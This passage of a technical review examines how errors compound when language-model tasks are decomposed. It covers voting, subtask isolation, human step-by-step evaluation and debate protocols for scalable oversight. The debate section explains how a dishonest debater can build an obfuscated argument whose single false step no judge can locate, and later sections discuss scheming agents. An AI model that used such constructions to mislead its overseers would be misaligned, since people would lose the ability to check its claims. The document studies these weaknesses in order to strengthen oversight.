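Errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which examines long chains of reasoning by language models, found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. Clustering makes error-free runs more common than the average error rate suggests. If 1% of steps fail, but always in groups of five, a new group starts at only about 0.2% of steps. The chance of completing 220 steps without an error is then about 64%, compared with 11% if errors were independent. The formula still works for clustered errors if p is the chance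 that a step is right when all the steps before it were right.

That chance may also fall as the model goes on reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes this model:

error rate at step d = e + g × d / L

Here e is the initial error rate, g is the rate at which the model's attention to earlier text weakens, and L is the number of steps over which it can still make good use of its own work. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, the chance of a run without errors is just over half after 100 steps and about 11% after 200. With a constant error rate of 0.1%, it would be 90% and 82%. This is an argument for decomposition, because each subtask gets a short new input and d starts again from zero.

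The formula has a more basic problem with summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong. Most of what a leaf summary contains also never reaches the top of the tree. The leaf summaries of an average book could hold up to 25,600 tokens, while the final summary could hold 384, or 1.5% as many. If the model gives a minor character the wrong job in chapter 12, the next composition task will probably leave out the job. A misread marriage proposal is much more likely to reach the final summary. So the 11% is not an estimate of how many book summaries would be good. A better formula has to allow for partial errors that shrink or disappear on the way up.

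### When errors level off and when they explode

Suppose that every composition task makes some mistakes of its own and also passes on a fraction S of the mistakes in each answer it receives:

error of a task = its own error + S × (sum of the errors of its subtasks)

In an even tree, where every composition task has b subtasks and every task adds the same error a, this gives:

error at height h = a × (1 + r + r² + … + r^h), where r = S × b

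The result depends on whether r is below, equal to or above 1. The table shows the number of mistakes when each task adds one of its own and combines ten answers:

| Share of mistakes passed on (S) | r | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 127 |

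In the first row, the total never exceeds a / (1 − r), which is two mistakes, however many levels the tree has. In the second, it grows by one mistake per level, and in the third it roughly doubles with each level. A small change in how much error a composition task passes on can therefore matter more than the number of levels.

For a book, S depends on what the mistakes are about. If a summary is as long as one of the ten summaries it combines, it keeps about a tenth of their text. If mistakes survive as often as everything else, their number would then grow steadily with height, as in the second row. Mistakes about minor details should survive less often, so their number should level off. But OpenAI's labelers complained most about confusion over characters, and a higher summary is especially likely to keep what the lower ones say about the main characters. That project also allowed higher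 summaries to be longer than lower ones, which gave mistakes more room to survive. We can't tell from the ratings which row fits, because readers scored each summary as a whole and didn't trace its mistakes back to a level of the tree.

*On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result that agrees with this arithmetic. The paper calls S the sensitivity. Each path from a task to the final answer contributes that task's own error, multiplied by S once for each step on the path, and the final error is at most the sum of these contributions. An even tree has b^d tasks at depth d, each with one path of length d to the top, so together they contribute a × (S × b)^d. Adding up the levels gives the formula above.

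The general version also covers structures that are not trees. If three higher tasks use the same answer, a mistake in that answer counts along three paths. The sum is an upper limit because mistakes can cancel out, for example when one number is 2 too high and another 2 too low.

Chen and colleagues tested their analysis on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to find the value of one variable from clues such as "A2 = B1 + B3", which it looked up one at a time. The model first named the variables it needed, the program found their values in the same way, and a second call to the model did the calculation. The model made very few mistakes in choosing the variables and more in the arithmetic. Sensitivity here is 1, because an input that is off by one can make a sum off by one. If every variable were the sum of four others, r would be 4, and errors of one in all the variables three levels down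 could make the answer off by 64. With sensitivity this high, the practical remedy is to make each task's own error very small. Asking the model to calculate step by step instead of answering directly made the whole program much more accurate.

Programs don't always combine answers by adding them. When a program merges several sorted lists, the largest error in the result may be no larger than the largest error in any one list. If it writes several versions of a piece of code and can test them, only one version needs to be correct. Writing more versions then makes the task more reliable, but only if the tests can recognize a correct one.

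### Splitting, solving and merging

The models so far use a single number for a task's own error, although that error may come from splitting the task, solving a leaf or combining the answers. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) measured these sources of error separately in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. Their program prompts Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, to split a problem, solve the pieces that are small enough, and merge the results. In the main test, the model had to take a certain letter from every word in a list and join the letters in order.

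They multiply the accuracies together:

accuracy on the whole = accuracy of splitting × accuracy of merging × accuracy on piece 1 × accuracy on piece 2 × …

The same formula applies to any piece that the model splits again. Splitting can therefore beat a direct attempt only if the model is more likely to get both the split and the merge right than to solve the whole problem in one go. Each piece must also be easier than the whole.

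For the following results, the instructions included examples of other kinds of problem but none of this kind. The last column shows what the formula predicts, assuming even trees with 2, 2, 4, 9, 16 and 16 leaves. These leaf counts fit the number of calls the program made per problem.

| Words in the list | Splitting | Solving a leaf | Merging | Whole problem | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
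| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% | 63% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% | 35% |
| 70 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 28% | 14% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% | 6% |

The formula predicts accuracy well for short lists but underestimates it for long ones. At 70 words, the program solved twice as many problems as predicted. This could be because most of the failed steps belonged to the same few lists, or because merging repaired some of the mistakes. The averages don't show which happened more.

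The model could split lists of any length, and its accuracy on the leaves fell only slightly after ten words, but its merging got much worse, presumably because it had to copy longer and longer strings of letters. Even if every leaf were correct, five merges at 81% accuracy each would produce a correct answer only about 35% of the time.

With worked examples of the same problem in its instructions, the program did far better, solving 84% of the 70-word lists. At 90 words it solved only 45%, as all three kinds of step became less accurate. Without such examples, it beat a baseline on lists of 20 words or more, where the baseline model reasoned through the whole list several times and chose its most consistent answer, so decomposition can be the better method even when most of its answers are wrong.

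Press and colleagues called failures to combine correct answers the compositionality gap. A model might correctly answer what year a singer was born and who won a tournament that year, but fail when asked who won the tournament in the year the singer was born. They found a failure rate of around 40% in 2022, when models had to answer the full question without their earlier answers in the prompt. A decomposition program supplies those answers, which makes the task easier. The Llama model's merging accuracy of 81% to 99% on lists of letters is a better guide to how such programs perform, though joining letters is much simpler than combining evidence.

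### Repairing a mistake while merging

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the model that it could fix any mistakes it found in the answers it was merging. In a second test, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The reversal needed the output of the first step, but the model sometimes referred to that output in the wrong format. When it did, the program sent out a subtask that read "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it.

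The merging step had access to the original problem and the wording of the subtasks, so the missing list was easy to detect. In such cases the model ignored the broken answers and solved the original problem directly. This repair depends on the whole problem being small enough for one call, so it would not work on a problem that needs decomposition.

Ordinary mistakes in the leaves were harder to catch. If a leaf returned one wrong letter, the merging step often copied it into the final answer because the letter looked plausible. A bad split of the task can do more damage than a bad leaf. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which categorizes AI agents' failures on long tasks, describes plans that omit a necessary action or put steps in the wrong order. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and the agent has fewer ways to recover as it goes on, especially after an action it can't undo.

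*ReCAP* (2025) describes an agent that keeps its hierarchy of tasks in view and can go back to revise an earlier decision. On long recipe-following tasks in a simulated environment, it outperformed a standard agent, which reasons in a single sequence, by 32% in one setting and 29% in another. The advantage was smaller on tasks with few steps. The two agents differ in both their hierarchy and their ability to backtrack, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting mistakes.

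### Voting through a million steps

Repeating a step is a more systematic way to correct errors in it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built at Cognizant AI Lab and tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate quickly fell to zero with more disks.

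MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The call contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. The strategy determines every move, so the model doesn't need to plan. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk.

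For each move, the program collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer takes all the other votes. Then:

chance of choosing the right answer = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is because flipping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes than the second, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also holds for the overall probabilities of the two outcomes.

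For a task of s steps, the chance of a perfect run is:

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

With k = 1 there is no voting, and this becomes p^s again. A slightly larger k changes the result dramatically, as these figures for a model that is right 99% of the time show:

| Lead required (k) | 220 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | practically 0% |
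| 3 | 99.98% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To succeed with probability t, the program needs this lead, rounded up:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p)

At 99% accuracy per call and a target of 95%, a lead of three is enough for a thousand steps and a lead of four for a million. The expected cost is approximately:

cost = c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

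Here c is the price of one call and v is the share of responses that the program accepts. A model with 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three and almost no rejected responses would need a little over three million calls for the 20-disk puzzle.

The size of each piece affects the cost much more. If one call made m moves, a vote would be correct only if every move in it was, and different samples would seldom agree on a long sequence. The formula then has an extra factor of 1 / p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy and the same lead, making 100 moves per call multiplies the cost by 2.7, and making 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

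Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. With one move per call, the rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, whereas *The Deterministic Horizon* describes error rates that rise during long reasoning. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, over o3-mini, which made fewer mistakes per move but would have cost more overall. The system accepted a move once it led by three votes, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes for each move.

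### What voting can't correct

The puzzle suited this method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model could carry out a known procedure. A short computer program could do the same without calling a model. They respond that the puzzle is a good test of reliability over many steps. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that a model could find such a procedure for a less familiar problem.

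Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers agree. Two calls that make the same move produce the same three numbers, but two good summaries of a chapter may not share a sentence. A model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, as the MAKER paper suggests, but it would make errors of its own.

A preliminary experiment relaxed both requirements. The program used one set of language model calls to propose ways of splitting a multiplication problem in two and another set to vote for the best proposal, then repeated this for the smaller problems. It used other calls to vote on the solutions in the same way. As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with two six-digit numbers. Open-ended work would be a harder test, because multiplication problems have a single correct answer and well-known ways to split them.

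The requirement most likely to fail elsewhere is that different calls make different mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a step more than half the time, voting makes the result worse. For example, if 40% of calls give the right answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%. One such step in a million would limit the whole run to the same chance of success, even if every other step were perfect.

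Even in this uniform puzzle, different calls sometimes made the same error. In a pilot test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The smallest disk was on the first peg, and the correct move took disk 2 from the third peg to the second. Several calls misread the order of the disks on the third peg, took disk 14 at the bottom for the top one, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The right answer eventually won, but most of the calls could plausibly misread some other position.

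MAKER reduces shared errors by rejecting any response that is too long or in the wrong format and asking again, instead of trying to repair it. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, often because the model was confused and arguing in circles. These long responses were so rare that rejecting them barely changed the average error rate. But rejecting both kinds of response did reduce the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead the vote to a wrong answer. The researchers also suggest rewording the instructions between calls or using different models, so that one unlucky wording doesn't cause errors in every vote.

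Repeating a call and voting on the answers doesn't help when the input lacks the necessary information. Repeated calls would probably not have corrected the mistaken marriage proposal in OpenAI's summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, since every call would have received the same short passage. If Ought's program selected the wrong paragraph of a paper, a hundred calls could all return "not mentioned". Voting corrects random errors in carrying out a step, so p should be measured separately for the steps that seem hardest, since an average over mostly easy steps can hide one that will fail every time.

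### Does isolating subtasks contain their mistakes?

Another approach is to limit how far a mistake can spread. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) describe a model that can pause and call itself on a subtask. The call starts with a new input and returns only its answer, and the program discards the reasoning behind it. They acknowledge that mistakes in subtasks may corrupt the final answer, but point out that a long chain of reasoning has the same problem. They argue that isolation offers some protection, because faulty reasoning in one subtask can't confuse the model when it works on a neighboring subtask or the parent.

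With isolation, a subtask that goes astray does no harm if it still returns the right answer. If it returns the wrong answer, the parent receives it just as it would without isolation. In the earlier model, isolation can lower the error that each task adds, but it doesn't lower S for the answers themselves.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles where the model must decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each call tries a value and passes the simplified puzzle to another call, which returns "yes" or "no". The parent call accepts a "yes" from either branch, so if a puzzle has no solution, a single mistaken "yes" makes the final answer wrong. With 50 dead ends and a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" at each, the model would get such a puzzle right only about 61% of the time, even if the program isolated the calls perfectly. A mistaken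 "no" may not affect the final answer if another branch also has a solution.

After training on easy and medium puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Guessing would get half right. Much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles, but they had no special training, so the comparison is weak evidence about isolation.

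A second experiment gives better evidence because it used the same small model and the same amount of training for each method. The task was to determine whether a player could force a win from a given position in Go on a four-by-four board. An exact solver supplied the correct sequence of steps.

| Method | Solver's steps reproduced, familiar lengths | Solver's steps reproduced, longer searches | Right result with valid steps, familiar lengths |
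|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain of reasoning | 73.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% |
| PENCIL, which erases finished reasoning but stays in one sequence | 71.0% | 5.6% | 90.6% |
| Recursive model | 91.8% | 38.5% | 96.9% |

The recursive model did best on every measure, as one would expect if isolation contained mistakes. But its inputs were also much shorter, with a maximum of 54 tokens, compared with 595 for PENCIL and 16,356 for the long chain. Shorter inputs alone could explain the improvement. PENCIL helps a little to separate the two explanations because it also removes finished reasoning. It did better than the long chain on valid steps but still failed on almost all of the longer searches, so removing old reasoning can't account for most of the recursive model's advantage on those searches.

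All three methods identified the right winner in more than 96% of familiar positions, including many where their steps were invalid. Because there were only two possible results, a wrong step often made no difference to the answer. A supervisor who checked only the winner would have found the methods almost equally good.

A direct test of containment would plant a mistake in a subtask's reasoning in some runs and in its returned answer in others, then compare the damage. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) comes close to testing the returned-answer case. It inserted a false fact into a model's description of a situation, then had the model predict what would happen over many steps. When each prediction became the input to the next call, the model carried the false fact forward. The false fact's effect faded under a method that never fed a predicted situation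 back in. A false answer returned to a parent task resembles a prediction that is fed back in, because the parent goes on working from it.

Isolation can also make a false answer harder to detect. A parent that receives only "no" can't detect that the subtask skipped a possibility. The merging step in Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' program detected a missing list because its input included both the subtask and the original problem. Yang and colleagues themselves relaxed the isolation for the logic puzzles. They repeated the original puzzle at the start of every call and kept the wording of each subtask alongside its answer in the parent's context.

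## How well can people judge one step without seeing the rest?

A person who judges a single step of an argument may have as little context as an isolated model call. Ought tested how much such a person can detect in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment on factored evaluation. People wrote and judged all the arguments without machine learning. The results still matter for systems that use models, because a person checking one step of a model's work has the same limited context.

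### Arguments about movie reviews

Each argument was about a review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotes. A second expert read the review and added quotes to rebut each step.

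Ought made 51 of these arguments, each in three versions, and analyzed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones.

| Version | What one judge saw | Steps | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The claim alone | 49 | 826 |
| Depth 1 | The claim, with quotes for and against it | 49 | 344 |
| Depth 2 | Either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, plus rebuttals | 207 | 1,552 |

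Judges never saw the review or the other steps. They gave the probability that a given claim was true, and those who judged a main claim from its subclaims had to assume that the subclaims were true. To combine the judgments on a step, the researchers took a chosen percentile of them and accepted the step if the result was above a threshold. They accepted an argument only if they had accepted every step.

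Without any evidence, judges performed at chance. Their median probability was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of the 51 right. The other versions did better:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

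These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each version after seeing the data. It picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With settings chosen this way, every false claim was rejected even at depth 0, where judges had no information to base a decision on. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

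The best depth-2 setting was also very cautious. It accepted a step only if its lowest or nearly lowest judgment was above 23%. An argument had about four steps with seven or eight judgments each, so one strong doubt among roughly thirty judgments could be enough to reject the whole argument. This kept out false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

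The results don't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. The difference was small, and some depth-2 judges had more text to work from.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used a middle setting that accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false arguments, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could rebut only with quotes, so they had no way to point out that this connection was missing.

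Missing context also caused problems. Another argument was that a film was about high-school activists, and its evidence was that the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist had graduated from college, but these clues were hard to fit into a 200-character quote.

Indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims. For example, a reviewer can make a film sound good over a paragraph without stating in any one sentence that it is good. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12.

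Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. OpenAI's labelers similarly disagreed more often when their input summaries were incoherent. The judges tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average probability they gave a claim was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Ought asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. Its employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited small trees. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Some people judged several steps of the same argument, although the researchers excluded judgments from those who said this had given them extra information. The proposed remedies, such as larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words, were untested.

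The missing evidence is the most worrying result for supervising models, because training a model to pass checks like these would reward arguments that leave evidence out. People who can see the whole answer when they repair code or check claims can at least look for what is missing.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An expert who had read the review could have pointed to the bad step in the argument about China. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which even the experts can't find the bad step. The arguments came up in tests of debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Here people played the debaters, and the questions were about physics. In each round, a debater split a claim into smaller ones and the debate moved to one of those, until the claim was simple enough for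 a judge with little knowledge of physics to assess.

In a debate, the judge decides whether to trust a huge argument after seeing a small part of it, and relies on an honest debater to steer the debate toward any flaw. The honest debater can't do this if they know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They show how to build such an argument in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things:

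1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two assertions imply F, so one must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so nobody can tell which it is without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false.

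Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. A judge who looks at any one step can reasonably consider it 99.9% likely to be true, so a judge who rejects arguments only for a weak step would accept this one. Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole argument about a 37% chance of being correct. The actual chance is zero, because one step is certain to be wrong, while the multiplication assumes that errors are independent. Checking 100 steps at random would find the flaw only about 10% of the time.

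Real arguments are less tidy, but Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Judges couldn't identify these by their length, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favor the honest side. An expert may know the answer from experience with similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

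Barnes acknowledged in the discussion below the post that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples therefore show that the problem can arise, but not how often. She also explained that the problem affects iterated amplification because a task tree may contain questions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, people can't always tell it from one that leads to the right answer.

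Barnes and Christiano still trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or if it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) bases its reply on the second kind. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for the subclaims, not find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It splits that subclaim in the next round, and a person judges the last one.

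Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in the last round is:

reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

Here direction is 1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said the estimate was too high, and 0 if it accepted the estimate. Truth is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims replace the person's verdict, so the prover can also gain when the estimates are inconsistent.

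Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator can also reject the main claim without contradicting these estimates. In the current version of the protocol, it gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so it can express that exactly one of the ten is false.

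But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for a true argument in which all ten subclaims are correct. It would be completely wrong about the conclusion, yet only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require true arguments to be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer changes, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If eight of 12 studies did, overturning two of the eight removes the majority. When the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If ten subclaims must all be true, overturning one at random is enough to change the conclusion. Each subclaim then has a one-in-ten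 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 10.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, a simple debate in which the opponent picks subclaims at random needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the training signal is useful. With ten subclaims, three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 1,000 debates for the simple protocol and on the order of 64 for the new one. If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

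The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Both this condition and stability are needed only so that a true claim can win. Without them, a dishonest prover still can't gain on average, but the protocol may reject true claims that have only fragile arguments. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of such arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them.

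The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it relies on the person's judgments in the last round. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, prompted a question about a prover that knows where a flaw is when the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two systems must have similar knowledge. The theorem had to be corrected in the July 2026 version because the first version defined stability incorrectly.

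Barnes praised the technical work but objected that it didn't solve the examples in her original post. She pointed out that the stability condition excluded arguments in which every step must be right. The corrected definition allows them if ρ is large enough, but then the protocol is no more efficient than random checking, so the correction doesn't fully answer her objection. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim. They leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell that the pieces are independent.

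Attempts to train models this way are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages. The estimators' accuracy did not clearly improve, and the provers' subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. Their debates were shallow, did not test obfuscation, and used other models in place of the human judge.

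### When experts disagree about a step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some subtasks will remain matters of judgment. The work discussed so far expects a person at the bottom of the tree to find a question with a clear answer. They consider a plan for AI agents to do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that a new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

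One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to that estimate. The experiment may have used a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and experts can reasonably disagree about how far results from such a model apply to a different one. If the person judging this step gets it wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current methods of scalable oversight assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly.

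According to the paper, splitting a task still helps as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task. Whether that is true of this kind of research is an open question, and the paper offers arguments rather than experiments.

The benefit also depends on how the verdicts combine. Suppose people judge the main task correctly 60% of the time and each of five subtasks correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the conclusion needs all five verdicts to be right, it has the support it needs only 33% of the time. If the five are separate lines of evidence and a majority decides, the result is right 94% of the time. But if the errors are not independent and all five verdicts are right or wrong together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single verdict.

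Bowkis and colleagues consider such shared errors a second obstacle. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If each paper had a 20% chance of being misleading and the errors were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases. If the shared theory is the only source of error, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20%. A judge who reads only one paper can't tell that the others rely on the same theory, even if every verdict on a single paper is reasonable.

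Prover-estimator debate can account for connections between subclaims, since its estimator can give probabilities for combinations of them. But someone still has to know that the connections exist. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on problems that laypeople find difficult but experts can grade, including problems where the evidence is connected in complicated ways.

### Specialists who can only rule out answers

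Some judgments are hard because they need knowledge from several fields. A cardiologist may be confident that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to estimate how often an AI system is right. The method divides supervision among experts without splitting the task, so each specialist can consider the whole case.

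The method needs multiple-choice questions with K possible answers and a specialist for each answer. For every question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks them whether the answer in their field is correct. A "yes" reveals the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the choice of specialist is random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Let A be the system's accuracy. Among the questions with a "no", the system gives the ruled-out answer only if it is wrong and happens to have picked that one of the K − 1 wrong answers:

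share of ruled-out answers given = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = 1 − (K − 1) × share of ruled-out answers given

Yin and colleagues write the same estimate as (K − 1) × q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer.

In an invented example with 400 questions and four possible answers each, about 100 of the specialists' replies will be "yes" and 300 "no". If the system gave the ruled-out answer to 20 of those 300 questions, or 6.7%, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.067, or 80%. Counting every answer to the 300 that wasn't ruled out as correct would have given 93%.

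The estimate is less precise than one from correct answers, because each ruled-out answer given lowers it by a full percentage point. Its variance is:

variance = (A + K − 2) × (1 − A) / number of "no" replies

The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the square root of this, 4.3 percentage points in the example. With 300 known answers, it would be 2.3 points. Matching that precision takes 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many "no" replies as known answers, or 3.5 times here.

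The "yes" replies give a separate estimate. If the system was right on 82 of those 100 questions, that estimate is 82%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. The result is about 81%, with a standard error of 2.9 points.

Tests of the method used existing benchmarks and simulated all the specialists' replies from the known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 "no" replies per run gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which matched its accuracy on the full set. The method did much worse on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries. There, the "no" replies gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the formula requires 71 "no" replies to match one known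 answer.

Yin and colleagues also used the replies to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each system, they calculated two versions of the score and reported the results of whichever performed better.

Real specialists would make mistakes, and even a few could change the estimate. In the example with 400 questions, suppose specialists wrongly answer "no" to five questions whose answer is in their own field. The system probably got four of them right, so the calculation counts those four correct answers as ruled out. The estimate falls from 80% to about 76%. Yin and colleagues suggest using existing techniques for noisy or biased labels, but they did not test these with specialists.

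The method is also better at measuring a system than at finding its mistakes. In the example, the system would be wrong on about 60 of the 300 questions with a "no", and the specialists would expose 20 of those errors. Open-ended work would have to be turned into a choice among fixed answers before the method could be used. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, since engineers responsible for different parts of a product can each rule out their own part as the source of a fault.

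## Does breaking up a model's answer help people find and fix its mistakes?

The judges in Ought's experiment each saw only one step and often failed to notice missing evidence. A programmer repairing a model's code can see all of it, but may still need an hour to find the mistake. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether dividing a program into smaller functions makes it easier to repair. A model first wrote the whole program, which was then split up to help the person fixing it.

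### Measuring how much a breakdown helps

Wen and colleagues scored each way of breaking up a program by how well people did with it. They called the score assistive value:

assistive value = ∫ (share of tests the program passes after t minutes of repair) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

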